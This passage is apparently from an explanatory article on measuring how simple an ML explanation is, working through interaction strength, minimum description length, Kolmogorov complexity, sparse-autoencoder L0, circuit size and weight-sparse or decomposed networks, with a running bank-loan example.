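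interaction strength = Σ (f(x) − m(x))² / Σ (f(x) − f̄)²

Here f is the original model and f̄ is its average output. A score of 0 means that the features' effects simply add up.

**Main effect complexity** is the average number of parameters needed to approximate each feature's effect with straight line segments, within a small error. The average gives more weight to features with larger effects. A feature with a straight-line effect has a complexity of 1.

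The bank's rule uses five features. If all 32 kinds of applicant are equally common, its main effect complexity is 1 and its interaction strength is 0.30. The rule just adds up points, but its threshold creates an interaction, because meeting one more condition changes the decision only for someone who already meets exactly two. If we measure the points total instead of the decision, interaction strength falls to 0, so the choice of output should appear next to the score.

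These measures can show that a large model behaves simply. Molnar and colleagues trained a random forest to predict bike rentals and measured an interaction strength of 0.06, which means that nine separate curves account for about 94% of the variation in its predictions. The measures can also help people choose a model. For predicting wine quality on a scale from 0 to 10, the most accurate model had an interaction strength of 0.64 and was off by 0.41 on average, while a model with straight-line effects and no interactions was off by 0.58.

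But short trees can score badly, as Molnar and colleagues acknowledge. On data about abalone, a tree of depth two that used a single feature had a main effect complexity of 3.0, while a random forest that used all eight features had 1.7. A tree's output jumps in steps, which take more parameters to describe than a gentle curve. The four-leaf lending tree above has an interaction strength of 0.5 if all eight kinds of applicant are equally common. Its debt condition has no main effect, because low debt helps applicants who meet the income condition but not the tenure condition, and hurts those who meet the tenure condition but not the income condition. A chart of main effects would wrongly show debt as irrelevant.

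A later paper, *Multi-Objective Optimization of Performance and Interpretability of Tabular Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2023), instead counts features, interactions and effects that change direction. It cautions that a model can score low on all three and still be complex.

### Trees with tests that do nothing

A tree's depth can also overstate the complexity of the rule it represents. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to follow hidden decision trees, to test whether interpretability tools help recover a rule. In one scenario, a model reads ten facts about a car and answers whether to buy it. A tree of depth three tests three of these fields on every path, and they drew the answers at the leaves at random while keeping yes and no roughly balanced. They wrote that each rule depends on exactly as many fields as the tree is deep.

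*How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) found that a decision tree's depth often overstated its complexity, because a test has no effect if both its branches lead to the same answers. One tree of depth three reduced to "yes if the car is used, otherwise no".

They examined 80 of the car models, 20 at each depth. For each, they calculated the *best one-field accuracy*, the highest accuracy that any rule based on a single field could reach on 100 sample cars.

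| Depth of tree | Average best one-field accuracy | Rules that one field reproduces |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 20 of 20 |
| 2 | 82.8% | 10 of 20 |
| 3 | 80.3% | 2 of 20 |
| 4 | 70.5% | 0 of 20 |

The result for depth two is about what we should expect. If the four leaves are equally common, a balanced tree has two yes leaves and two no leaves, which can be arranged in six ways. Two of these arrangements make the second field irrelevant, and another two make the first field irrelevant if both branches apply the same test to the second. So between a third and two thirds of these trees should need only one field.

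Wang and colleagues noticed the problem because of a suspicious correlation. They had AI agents infer each model's rule from ten of its decisions, usually with the output of an interpretability tool, and then tested the inferred rule on 90 more cars. Agents did better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge and conversational ability. An agent that saw only the ten decisions showed the same pattern, even though the model's general ability couldn't have helped that agent. The likely explanation was that simple rules are easier to infer and also do less damage to a model during training.

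To correct for this, they took both sets of depth-adjusted scores, removed whatever best one-field accuracy could predict, and correlated what was left. No correlation with general ability remained statistically significant. Their main analysis didn't need the correction because it compared each model with a retrained version that followed the same rule.

They call the underlying quantity "effective complexity", though it differs from Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez's measure of the same name. They concede that best one-field accuracy is an imperfect proxy for it. For example, the bank's rule scores 69%, because income alone predicts 22 of the 32 decisions. A rule that approved people who met exactly one of the income and debt conditions would score only 50%. It would therefore count as more complex than the bank's rule, although it uses two conditions rather than five.

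When we know the tree, it is safer to delete the tests that never affect the answer before counting. When we have only the model, Molnar and colleagues' count of features used would show that the one-field tree depends on a single field, since changing the other two never changes the answer. The count would be the same whether a field decides half the cases or only a handful, so it makes sense to also report the accuracy of the best one-field rule.

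## Comparing different kinds of explanation by description length

Leaves and coefficients are different units, but we can compare a tree with a formula by writing both in the same code and counting the bits each takes. The number of bits is the explanation's *description length*, and in principle we can use it to compare rules, counterfactuals and attributions too. The sender and receiver have to agree on the code beforehand, and lengths are comparable only within that code.

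### Paying for what an explanation leaves open

An explanation may be short just because it explains very little. The *two-part code* deals with this by adding the bits needed to state whatever the explanation leaves open. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) gives the usual formula:

total = L(H) − log₂ P(D | H)

The *minimum description length* principle is to prefer the explanation H with the smallest total L(H) − log₂ P(D | H), where D is the data H is supposed to account for. L(H) is the length of H in bits, and P(D | H) is the probability of the data according to H. The second term is 0 if H predicts all the data with certainty, and it grows as the data become more surprising under H.

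Suppose the bank wants to send its decisions for all 32 kinds of applicant to someone who knows the five conditions and which of them our applicant meets. Each message starts with two bits for the kind of explanation: none, a guarantee, a set of changes, or a rule of the form "at least k of these". Five more bits mark the conditions the explanation names, and a rule takes another three bits for k. Each decision that the explanation doesn't settle takes one more bit.

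| Explanation | Its own length | Decisions left open | Total for all 32 decisions | Total for this applicant only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 32 | 34 | 3 |
| Guarantee of refusal | 7 | 28 | 35 | 7 |
| Changes | 7 | 30 | 37 | 7 |
| Whole rule | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The whole rule is the longest explanation but gives by far the shortest total for all 32 decisions. If we only want to convey this applicant's decision, the shortest message is "refused", with no explanation, because a single yes-or-no decision takes one bit and can't be compressed further. The two-part code therefore suits explanations of a pattern in many decisions but is a poor way to choose what to write in a letter to one applicant.

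The table leaves out the contribution list because the code cannot write fractions. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well and colleagues, 2025) encodes each number as a sign, a numerator and a denominator. In that code, 1/10 is shorter than 0.02234 (1117/50,000), even though 0.02234 is the smaller number. Likewise, a contribution of −1/4 would be much shorter than one of −0.2497.

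They used this code to choose between small neural networks that predict the next symbol in a string. In one task, every string was a run of a's followed by the same number of b's. A search that minimized the two-part total found a network of 139 bits, with which the training data took 1,529 bits to encode. A search that minimized only errors, with a loose cap on size, found a network of 430 bits, with which the data took 1,488. The second network was 291 bits longer but shortened the data by only 41 bits. Its score on new strings was 13% worse than the theoretical optimum, compared with 0.1% for the smaller network.

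However, the correct model doesn't always have the shortest total description length. For strings of matching parentheses and brackets, the search started from a 579-bit network that solved the task exactly, but replaced it with a 327-bit network that scored 2% worse than the optimum on new strings.

Measuring in bits also captures complexity that a count of non-zero weights (L0) misses. Abudy and colleagues point out that a network could in principle store an entire body of text in the digits of a single weight, which would still count as one part under L0.

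### The number of cases replaces λ

The weighted sum of unfaithfulness and complexity required us to choose λ, the penalty for each additional feature. The two-part code determines this penalty because it measures both terms in bits. We can apply it to the lender with thirty inputs and four surrogates. We assume each feature takes ten bits, about five to identify it among the thirty and five for its weight. We also have to state whether the surrogate is right in each case, which takes an average of 0.72 bits per case at 80% agreement and 0.29 bits at 95%.

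| Surrogate | Total for 20 cases | Total for 100 cases | Total for 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 features, 80% agreement | **34** | 92 | 742 |
| 4 features, 93% | 47 | **77** | 406 |
| 5 features, 92% | 58 | 90 | 452 |
| 9 features, 95% | 96 | 119 | **376** |

The two-feature surrogate has the shortest description length for up to 56 cases, the four-feature one from there to 628, and the nine-feature one after that. This dependence on the number of cases makes sense if we are trying to learn a pattern from limited data. *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length* (2025), which is about finding formulas in scientific data, explains that another parameter has to improve the fit by some minimum amount to be worth including. But the dependence makes much less sense if we are choosing what to show an applicant, who would get a letter with nine features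 instead of four because the lender had tested its surrogates on 700 cases instead of 600.

The choice of code also brings in assumptions about what is likely. In *Learning Logical Rules using Minimum Message Length* (2025), the length of a rule is −log₂ of its probability before anyone has seen the data. *Bayesian symbolic regression* (2025) also links length to prior probability, so formulas that are more plausible beforehand take fewer bits. A rule can then be long just because it is unexpected. "Refuse everyone born in May" is easy to follow, but if we gave it a probability of one in a million, it would take about 20 bits, twice as many as the bank's whole rule.

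We can measure how much an explanation helps with prediction instead of writing the explanation in a code. In *prequential coding*, a model predicts each case in turn and learns from the result. The total code length is the sum of −log₂ of the probabilities it gave to the actual outcomes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* uses this method as part of a test of how well explanations help to predict a model's outputs. It applies the method to explanations that highlight important words, using only the highest importance scores. A low total is evidence that the highlights are informative, but the predictor is another model, and it may find patterns in the scores that a person would miss.

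### Kolmogorov complexity

We made up the code for the bank's messages, and another code would give different lengths. *Kolmogorov complexity* is an attempt to avoid relying on a special-purpose code. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) defines the Kolmogorov complexity of an explanation as the length of the shortest program that gives the explanation's answer for every input. A program can use regularities that a simpler code can't. Suppose a surrogate has a thousand weights and each is double the one before. A code that lists every weight needs thousands of bits, but a program can generate them all in a line or two.

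No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every text. Suppose one could. We could use it to write a second program that goes through every possible text in order and prints the first one whose complexity is over a million bits. The second program would contain only the complexity calculator, a loop and the number one million, which might come to 100,000 bits. (If the calculator is longer than that, we can pick a number larger than a million.) But no program of under a million bits can print a text that complex, so the calculator can't exist.

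We can't find the shortest program by running every short program to see what it prints, because some of them never stop and no general method can identify which. Any program we find that prints the right output gives an upper limit on the complexity, but in general we can't be sure that there isn't a shorter one.

The other difficulty is that the length depends on the programming language. The *invariance theorem* limits this dependence. Between any two general-purpose languages, the complexity of an explanation differs by at most c bits, where c is the same for every explanation. We can prove this by taking the shortest program in one language and putting an interpreter for that language, written in the other, in front of it. The interpreter adds the same number of bits whatever the program does.

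The proof bounds the difference by an additive constant, not the constant factor that Rao describes. The constant is negligible for complex functions, as Rao says, but it can be large relative to a short explanation. If the interpreter takes 10,000 bits, the choice of language can change the length of a ten-million-bit model by at most 0.1%, but it could easily reverse which of two explanations, of 10 and 40 bits, is shorter. We could even design a language in which "at least three of five" is a single symbol. For explanations that fit on a page, Kolmogorov complexity therefore depends on language about as much as the counts it was meant to replace.

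Kolmogorov complexity also ignores how long a program takes to run. Rao says that it corresponds to the minimal cognitive resources needed to understand a function, but this seems doubtful. A short program can print the digits of pi, but nobody could use it to work out the millionth digit in their head.

### Three kinds of simplicity

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, ask how to choose between rival explanations of a neural network's internal workings. They separate three measures of simplicity, and lower is better for each:

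- **Parsimony** is the number of entities that the explanation posits.
- **Conciseness** is its description length in bits.
- **Kolmogorov complexity** is the length of the shortest program that generates it.

They warn that different forms of simplicity may rank explanations differently. In the earlier loan example, the two changes are more parsimonious, but the three-condition guarantee can be more concise. The surrogate with doubling weights is neither parsimonious nor concise in a code that lists every weight, yet it has low Kolmogorov complexity.

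Ayonrinde and Jaburi object to counting entities because it is often unclear what counts as one, and because a count treats a very complicated entity the same as a very simple one. For example, "income" and "the output of the credit agency's neural network" would each count as one condition. So in their scoring guide, they give full marks for simplicity only to methods that use conciseness or Kolmogorov complexity, and they call parsimony a weak form of simplicity. They cite sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into features, as a case where replacing a count with description length solved several problems.

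Bits are not a complete answer either, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that finding the right measure of simplicity for interpretability is still an open question. But they do use a complexity measure in a test of whether an explanation is "hard to vary", an idea they take from the physicist David Deutsch. An explanation passes if no small edit would increase this score:

log(accuracy) − complexity

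Accuracy here is the probability of the observed data given the explanation. If we measure complexity in bits, subtracting it from the base-2 log of accuracy gives the negative of the two-part total, so an explanation is hard to vary if no small edit would shorten the whole message. The bank's rule is hard to vary in our code. For example, changing "three" to "four" doesn't shorten the rule and makes it get ten of the 32 decisions wrong.

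### What the reader already knows

Ayonrinde and Jaburi write conciseness as |E|_B, the length of explanation E given a *background theory* B. The same explanation can therefore have different lengths for different readers. Someone who knows nothing about the bank needs all ten bits of the rule. An employee who knows that every product uses the same five conditions, and that only the number required varies, needs just the three bits for k. An employee who already knows the policy needs none, because the sender has to send the rule only if the receiver doesn't know it, as *Learning Logical Rules using Minimum Message Length* explains.

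This measure is a better fit than any count of parts for the idea that simplicity depends on the explainee. But nobody can write down everything an applicant knows, so we have to guess at B. A bank could make any letter look concise by assuming a well-informed reader. Anyone who reports a description length should therefore state what they assume the reader knows, and should use the same B when comparing two explanations for the same person.

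### File size, word count and ratings by language models

Most people who want a general measure of length use something easier to compute. DFKI's catalogue describes an explanation's file size in bytes as a generally applicable measure, on the assumption that sparse explanations are easier to compress.

File size works best for large explanations, such as heat maps. Compression programs add at least a few bytes of their own (18 or more for the common format gzip), so compressing a one-line letter usually makes it longer. They also work mainly by shortening repetition. If the bank's policy were written as ten if-then rules, gzip would shorten repeats of the word "income", but it wouldn't reduce the ten rules to "at least three of five". A heat map can compress well just because it is smooth, or because the software has stretched a coarse grid over the image.

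A well-compressed explanation may also be harder to use. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that explanations should be *locally decodable*, meaning that we can look up one part without unpacking the whole. They note that a compressed explanation without this property takes a lot of computation to query and doesn't help people understand. For example, an applicant couldn't read the bank's letter if it arrived as a zip file printed in hexadecimal, even though it would contain the same information.

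For explanations in ordinary language, DFKI's catalogue suggests counting words or sentences. This measures something that people read, but it treats "debt" and "collateralization" as equally complex, and it favors vague explanations. For example, "Your application did not meet our criteria" has seven words, so it would score as simpler than almost any letter that gave a reason.

Another option is to have a language model rate conciseness. Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone*, had four models classify images and explain their answers in formats that ranged from free text to formal logic. A separate model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, rated the explanations from 1 to 5 on nine qualities, including conciseness, defined as conveying only necessary information without redundancy. The rater can therefore penalize padding, which a word count doesn't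 separate from content.

However, the rating doesn't measure size, because an explanation with fifty conditions could deserve a 5 if all fifty were necessary. The rating also depends on what is redundant given the model's knowledge, which is far broader than that of most explainees. Three researchers rated 192 of the same trials, and the model's ratings correlated with the average human rating at above 0.60 on six of the nine qualities. That is reasonable agreement overall, but it doesn't show that the ratings of each quality are reliable, so anyone who relies on the conciseness scores should check them against human ones.

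### What a simpler explanation has to get wrong

We can't compute Kolmogorov complexity, but we can use it in proofs. Rao assumes that an explanation is a function with an answer for every input, and measures the complexity of both the model and the explanation by the length of their shortest programs. Rao then proves the *complexity gap theorem*, that any explanation significantly simpler than the model must give a different answer for at least one input. If the explanation gave the same answer as the model for every input, its program would also be a program for the model. The model's shortest program could then be no longer than the explanation's, so the explanation couldn't be simpler.

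In this theorem, a model's complexity is the length of the shortest exact description of what it does, not the model's size. The theorem only rules out explanations that are simpler than this description. Even a network with a million weights has a tiny Kolmogorov complexity if it makes the same decisions as the bank's rule.

Rao uses a counting argument that gives a rough idea of how often such a description exists. There are fewer than 2²¹ programs of 20 bits or fewer, but 2³² possible policies for five yes-or-no conditions. Fewer than one policy in 2,000 can therefore have a description of 20 bits or fewer, whatever the language. The bank's policy has one in our code because people designed it, but we can't assume the same of a trained network's policy.

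The gap theorem also doesn't establish how many inputs the explanation gets wrong, which could be as few as one in a billion. Rao concludes that no regulatory framework can pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can interpret, and negligible error at once. But the proof measures error at the single worst input, and a regulator who cared about average error might well consider one mistake in a billion negligible.

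The errors are frequent for functions with no pattern, such as one that assigns yes or no at random to every combination of many inputs. Rao's argument shows that any explanation of such a function shorter than about 18% of the full table of answers almost certainly gets at least a quarter of the answers wrong. (The paper states this for explanations nearly as long as the table, but the proof doesn't support that.) Real models are not random functions, so this is a worst case.

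Rao also proves that explanations near one input can be very simple. Suppose a model's output can change by at most L for each unit of distance between inputs, and we accept an error of δ. Within a distance of δ/L from the applicant, the output can't differ from the applicant's by more than δ, so a single number is accurate enough for the whole neighbourhood. But that number can be just as uninformative as the one-word surrogate "refuse". Rao claims that explanations stay almost as short in larger neighbourhoods, but the argument assumes a program can return the right value for each small region without storing those values, which won't be true in general.

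### Good models of complicated tasks

*Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* adds the model's performance to the trade-off. Its main theorem applies to systems that give each possible output a probability, such as language models. For a question x and a correct answer y, it states that, apart from a logarithmic term and a constant:

−log₂ Q(y | x) + length of explanation ≥ C(y | x)

Q(y | x) is the probability that the AI assigns to the correct answer, so the first term is small if the AI performs well. C(y | x) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the answer given the question. The explanation has to be completely faithful, meaning that a fixed program can compute the AI's probabilities from it to any precision.

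The proof uses a two-part code. We first send the explanation, from which the receiver can calculate the probability of every possible answer. We then use those probabilities to encode the correct answer, which takes about −log₂ Q(y | x) bits. Together the two parts are enough to produce the answer, so they can't be much shorter than the shortest program that produces it. If the answer has a complexity of 10,000 bits and the AI's probabilities let us encode it in 2,000, the explanation must be at least about 8,000 bits long.

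So four things can't all be true at once: the task is complex, the AI performs well, the explanation is completely faithful, and the explanation is short. The argument uses shortness as a proxy for interpretability because nobody can understand an explanation that is too long to read. By the paper's calculation, a person reading nonstop for a year would take in about 4 billion bits. A model with 7 billion parameters, compressed to four bits each, has 28 billion bits, so just reading it would take seven years.

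The theorem also applies to completely faithful explanations of a single response, but it requires much less of them. A response's complexity can't be much greater than its length, so the theorem never requires the explanation to be much longer than the response. For a yes-or-no decision like the applicant's, it sets no minimum length. It requires more of an explanation that has to cover everything a model does, because we can then treat a long list of questions and answers as one input and one output.

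Nobody can calculate how strong the limit is for a real system. The paper sees little hope of computing the complexity of a realistic task, and only hypothesizes that it is large because text generation did not work well until models became very large. The limit constrains an explanation's length only if the answers contain detail that is predictable but takes a long time to state. For example, if the only right answer to a question were one fixed string of 10,000 random digits, there would be no uncertainty, yet a complete explanation of an AI that gave this answer would have to contain the string. Uncertainty about the answer is not enough. If we replace Kolmogorov complexity with entropy, the inequality no longer limits the length of the explanation, because even a perfect AI's average surprise is at least as large as the entropy.

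The paper recommends giving up complete faithfulness and explaining only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for the application. It also accepts that a bank could instead use a simple surrogate as its actual model, which would perform worse but could be explained completely. It proves nothing about explanations that are, say, 95% faithful, and leaves those to future work.

Neither paper rules out short explanations that are exactly true. The guarantee of refusal is always correct for four of the 32 kinds of applicant, but it doesn't cover the other 28, so it isn't an explanation under Rao's definition. A guarantee like this could be just as short for a model whose full behaviour would take years to read.

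## Measuring sparsity in explanations of a network's internals

The explanations so far describe how a model's output depends on its inputs. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to explain what happens inside a neural network between the two. They also prefer explanations with few parts, but what counts as a part is much less clear. A network's internal state is a long list of unlabelled numbers, unlike the bank's five named conditions.

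### Describing a state with a few features

When GPT-2, an early language model, reads a text, its state at each layer is a list of 768 numbers for every *token* (a word or piece of a word). Individual numbers in this list often seem to respond to several unrelated concepts. A popular hypothesis, called *superposition*, is that networks represent each concept as a direction in the space of possible states, have more of these directions than neurons, and add up the directions of whichever concepts are present. In an example from *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025), the state for the word "Canada" might be the sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun".

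A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that tries to undo this. It learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rebuilds each state from a few of them:

state ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + a_D d_D

Here D is the size of the dictionary, each d is a feature's direction, and each a is the strength of that feature in the current state. Most of the strengths are zero. L0 is the number of nonzero strengths, usually averaged over many tokens. Researchers either fix L0 before training or adjust a sparsity penalty until L0 reaches the level they want.

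If the bank used a neural network, an autoencoder might describe the network's internal state for our applicant with features for low income, high debt, short credit history and missed payments. L0 would then be 4, regardless of how many features the dictionary had.

### Fewer features can take more bits

A larger dictionary usually lets an autoencoder reach the same accuracy with fewer active features, because it can include more specialized ones. But it also takes more bits to say which features are active. Suppose each active feature costs its index in the dictionary plus 8 bits for its strength. With 20 active features out of 16,384, each index takes 14 bits and the whole state takes 440. With 16 active out of 1,048,576, each index takes 20 bits and the state takes 448. L0 fell by a fifth, yet the description got slightly longer. (The order in which we list the features doesn't matter,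 so a better code would save 61 bits in the first case and 44 in the second, which widens the gap to 25 bits.)

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, proposed choosing autoencoders by description length instead of L0. Their upper bound on the bits per token is:

bits ≤ L0 × (B + log₂ D)

B is the number of bits used for each active feature's strength. For one GPT-2 autoencoder, with 65 active features out of 25,000 and 7 bits per strength, this gives 1,405 bits. Sending the 768 original numbers at the same precision would take 5,376 bits.

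A dictionary at the other extreme has a separate entry for every possible text of 128 tokens, so L0 is 1, the lowest it can be. The paper gives the description length as 13,993 bits, but it seems to have multiplied B by the length of the index where its formula adds them. The formula gives about 2,006 bits. With that figure, the ordinary autoencoder still has the shortest description of the three, but by a much smaller margin, and it is the only one that loses information.

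A bigger problem with the giant dictionary is that someone would have to send it. Ayonrinde and colleagues leave the dictionary out of the bound because its size is fixed and becomes negligible with enough data. This is reasonable for the ordinary autoencoder, whose dictionary has 19.2 million numbers. At 8 bits per number, the bits saved by not sending the original states would offset the dictionary's size after about 39,000 tokens. With a dictionary that has an entry for every text, the savings would never offset its size.

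One test of the idea compared autoencoders that reconstructed images of handwritten digits with the same error. The one with the shortest description had learned features that looked like pen strokes, which many digits share. Sparser autoencoders had features that looked like whole digits from the dataset, and denser ones had small fragments and points.

Description length also gives a way to decide when to split a feature. Suppose 10% of the bank's applicants have a low income, 10% have high debt, and the two are independent. An autoencoder could learn one feature for each problem, or three features that never overlap, for "low income only", "high debt only" and "both". Splitting always lowers L0, here from 0.20 to 0.19 active features per applicant. But if we encode each feature separately, the description grows from 0.94 to 0.95 bits. If instead 9% of applicants had both problems, splitting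 would shorten the description from 0.94 to 0.60 bits, so a feature for "both" would be worth having.

Besides a short description, Ayonrinde and colleagues require *independent additivity*, meaning that we can understand several features together by understanding each one separately. Without it, a reader might have to learn what every combination does, and 25,000 features form 312 million pairs.

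### The wrong L0 gives the wrong features

Researchers often compare autoencoders by plotting reconstruction error against L0, as if any reasonably low L0 were a legitimate choice. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this assumption with artificial data, for which they knew the true features and how many were active on average.

One test had 50 true features, with an average of 11 active at a time. An autoencoder with an L0 of 11 recovered them all. With an L0 of 18 it still found many of the right features, but with an L0 of 5 every feature it learned was a mixture of several true ones. Even a slightly low L0 caused mixing in a smaller test, where the true L0 was 2. An autoencoder that started from the correct answer and was then trained with an L0 of 1.8 mixed part of its fifth feature into the other four.

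The autoencoder mixes features because this reduces its error. Suppose an applicant has both a low income and high debt, represented with equal strength, but only one feature may be active. A pure "low income" feature misses the debt, while a blend of the two reproduces both exactly. With L0 set to 5, the autoencoder with mixed features had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true features. Someone comparing the two on the usual plot would therefore have rejected the correct dictionary.

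Counting bits doesn't help identify the correct dictionary here. Both dictionaries have 50 features with 5 active, so the bound gives them the same description length, and the wrong one is more accurate.

Features that rarely occur together also get mixed, with a negative sign. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that a feature for French poetry might include a small negative amount of a Harry Potter feature. They propose checking for mixing by measuring how similar the dictionary's directions are, since features that share components point in similar directions. In the artificial data, this similarity was lowest at the true L0. In Gemma-2-2b, a small language model from Google, the L0 indicated by this check was also the one at which a few features were best at detecting known concepts. By this standard, most of the autoencoders that researchers commonly use have too low an L0.

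It is safer to start training with L0 too high than too low. When the researchers lowered L0 from 20 to 11 during training, the autoencoder still learned the correct features, but when they raised it from 2 to 11, many features stayed wrong.

### Concepts with more than one dimension

All of this assumes that each concept is a single direction. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) argue in *Structuring Sparsity* that many visual concepts have an internal structure. For example, a curve can face any way, and a model may represent the possible orientations as points on a loop. An ordinary autoencoder has to cover the loop with several features, which inflates L0.

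They group directions into blocks and count the active blocks instead, so a state can use every direction in an active block without raising the count. This can save many bits. Suppose we divide 16,384 directions into 4,096 blocks of four, and a state uses all four directions in each of five blocks. Naming the 20 directions separately takes 440 bits, as before. Naming the five blocks and giving four strengths for each takes 5 × (12 + 32) = 220 bits. But if the state used only one direction from each block, five separate features would take 110 bits and the blocks would still take 220.

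The better choice therefore depends on how many dimensions real concepts have. Fel and colleagues trained three versions of their method on DINOv3, an image model. All three described the model's states in fewer bits than methods based on single directions, and the concepts they found typically had two to four dimensions. On artificial data made by adding up points from known shapes, the blocks recovered 93% to 97% of the variance of each shape, compared with about 53% for an ordinary autoencoder. That test suits their method because they generated the data the way the method assumes.

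### Random networks have readable features too

L0 and description length don't measure whether a person could understand a feature. With tens of thousands of features to check, researchers usually ask a language model to describe each one from texts that activate it. They then test whether a language model can use the description to identify which tokens in other texts activate the feature.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with the weights replaced by random numbers. In many settings, the trained and random versions received similar automated interpretability scores. The gap was clearer for the smallest models, but the scores overlapped for the largest one. Scores fell to near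 chance only when the researchers fed the trained network random noise in place of words.

They did find a difference in how many distinct tokens activated each feature, which they measured by entropy. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens than those in earlier layers, while in the random networks, features in every layer tended to respond to only one or a few. A feature that fires only for the word "debt" is very easy to describe, but even an untrained network can have one. The simplest features here are therefore the least informative about what a model has learned, so it makes sense to report a randomized network's scores alongside those of the trained one.

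### When a circuit is small enough, and when it is too small

Features describe a network's state but don't explain how it gets from one state to the next. To explain that, researchers look for a circuit and measure its size by counting its *nodes* (such as neurons) or *edges* (the connections between them).

To check a circuit, researchers usually switch off the rest of the network, for instance by fixing each part's output at its average value. If the circuit still produces the behaviour, it is sufficient. Two further tests concern its size. A circuit is *minimal* if it has no superfluous parts, and *complete* if it contains everything the network uses for the behaviour, including backups.

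These two goals can conflict with a simple search for the smallest circuit. Suppose the bank's network has two units, A and B, that both detect low income, and either is enough. A circuit with only A is sufficient and smaller than one with both. But it isn't complete, because switching off A stops the circuit from detecting low income, while in the whole network B still detects it. Someone who relied on the smaller circuit would wrongly predict that switching off A changes the bank's decisions.

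Backups complicate the test for minimality. If a circuit contains both a unit A and its backup B, removing either one alone changes nothing, so both look superfluous. A better test is whether removing a part makes a difference after we have removed some set of other parts. Removing A makes a difference once B is gone, so A belongs in the circuit.

### Training networks to have small circuits

Circuits in ordinary networks are often too large to read. In the OpenAI paper *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this problem by training language models in which nearly all the weights are zero. The models learned to predict Python code, and in the sparsest ones only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

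The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or a double quote. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept the error below a set level. This error limit is a faithfulness floor. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary dense models that predicted code equally well.

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another responds positively to double quotes and negatively to single ones. Later in the network, an attention head, which copies information between positions in the text, finds the quotation mark and copies its type to the end of the string.

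The circuits were also necessary, in the sense that switching off their nodes in the full model severely damaged its performance. The small circuit for low income would fail this test because of the backup. But the test could miss a backup for one part of a circuit if the other parts had none.

Edge counts can also leave out connections and components. The simplified diagram of another circuit, which determines whether a list closes with one bracket or two, shows 7 nodes and 4 edges. But the channels in that circuit have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the written description omits another 59 components, with 1,217 more edges. Gao and colleagues call circuit size only a proxy for interpretability. Working out what each of three circuits did took them about one researcher-day.

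The bracket circuit could be used to predict mistakes, which is more convincing than the count. The circuit measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the whole text, so a very long list should dilute the signal. The full model did fail on long nested lists, and so did dense models of similar ability.

The main drawback is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability, for both training and use. The researchers don't expect sparse models ever to match the leading models, and they had trouble keeping sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. In early experiments, they trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with a translation between the two at each layer. Changing the sparse model's representation of "quote type" then changed the dense model's choice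 of quotation mark.

Gao and colleagues found that a larger model with the same number of non-zero weights was more capable and easier to interpret. The two models have the same L0, but the larger one takes slightly more bits to write down because each non-zero weight has more possible positions. With ten times as many positions, each non-zero weight takes about 3.3 more bits.

The individual weights in a circuit may also be hard to understand, even when there are few of them. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) had a language model write a rule for when a given weight matters, such as "after a word for speaking". They then removed the weight and restored it only at positions where the rule applied. A rule passed if this recovered at least 75% of the lost performance, restoring the weight everywhere else instead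 recovered at most 25%, and the rule applied to no more than half of all positions.

On new text, 15% of the non-zero weights they sampled from Gao and colleagues' model reliably passed. In a second sparse model, trained on simple stories, 9.6% did, compared with 1.5% in its dense counterpart and 0.4% in another dense model. Sparse training helps a great deal, but most of the remaining weights still have no short rule for when they matter, and such a rule doesn't explain what a weight does.

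### Splitting up the weights of an ordinary network

Another approach keeps the original network and divides its weights into pieces. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition, a method with three goals drawn from the minimum description length principle. The pieces should add up to the original weights, each input should need as few pieces as possible, and each piece should be simple. A piece can spread over many neurons and layers. For example, one piece might store the fact that the sky is blue, and removing it should make no difference on inputs that don't use that fact.

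That method recovered the known mechanisms of three toy networks. Its successor, VPD, works on a real though small language model with 67 million parameters. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, divide each of its main weight matrices into *rank-one* pieces, which read a single direction from the network's state and write a single direction. A second network estimates how important each piece is for each token. Training minimizes a weighted sum of five quantities:

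- the change in output when unimportant pieces are weakened or removed at random
- the change in output when an adversary chooses the most damaging way to do this
- the total importance of the pieces on each token
- how often each piece is important, which discourages pieces that do several jobs
- the difference between the original weights and the sum of the pieces.

The adversary enforces a strict version of completeness. If two pieces cancel each other out, both have to count as important, because removing only one has an effect even though removing both has none.

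The result was 9,972 pieces in use, of which an average of 205 (2.1%) had any importance for a given token. The pieces are less impressive at reproducing the model. The table gives the prediction error and the share of its training compute that the model had used when it performed equally well.

| Pieces used | Prediction error | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
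| All pieces | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Important pieces, with the others weakened at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
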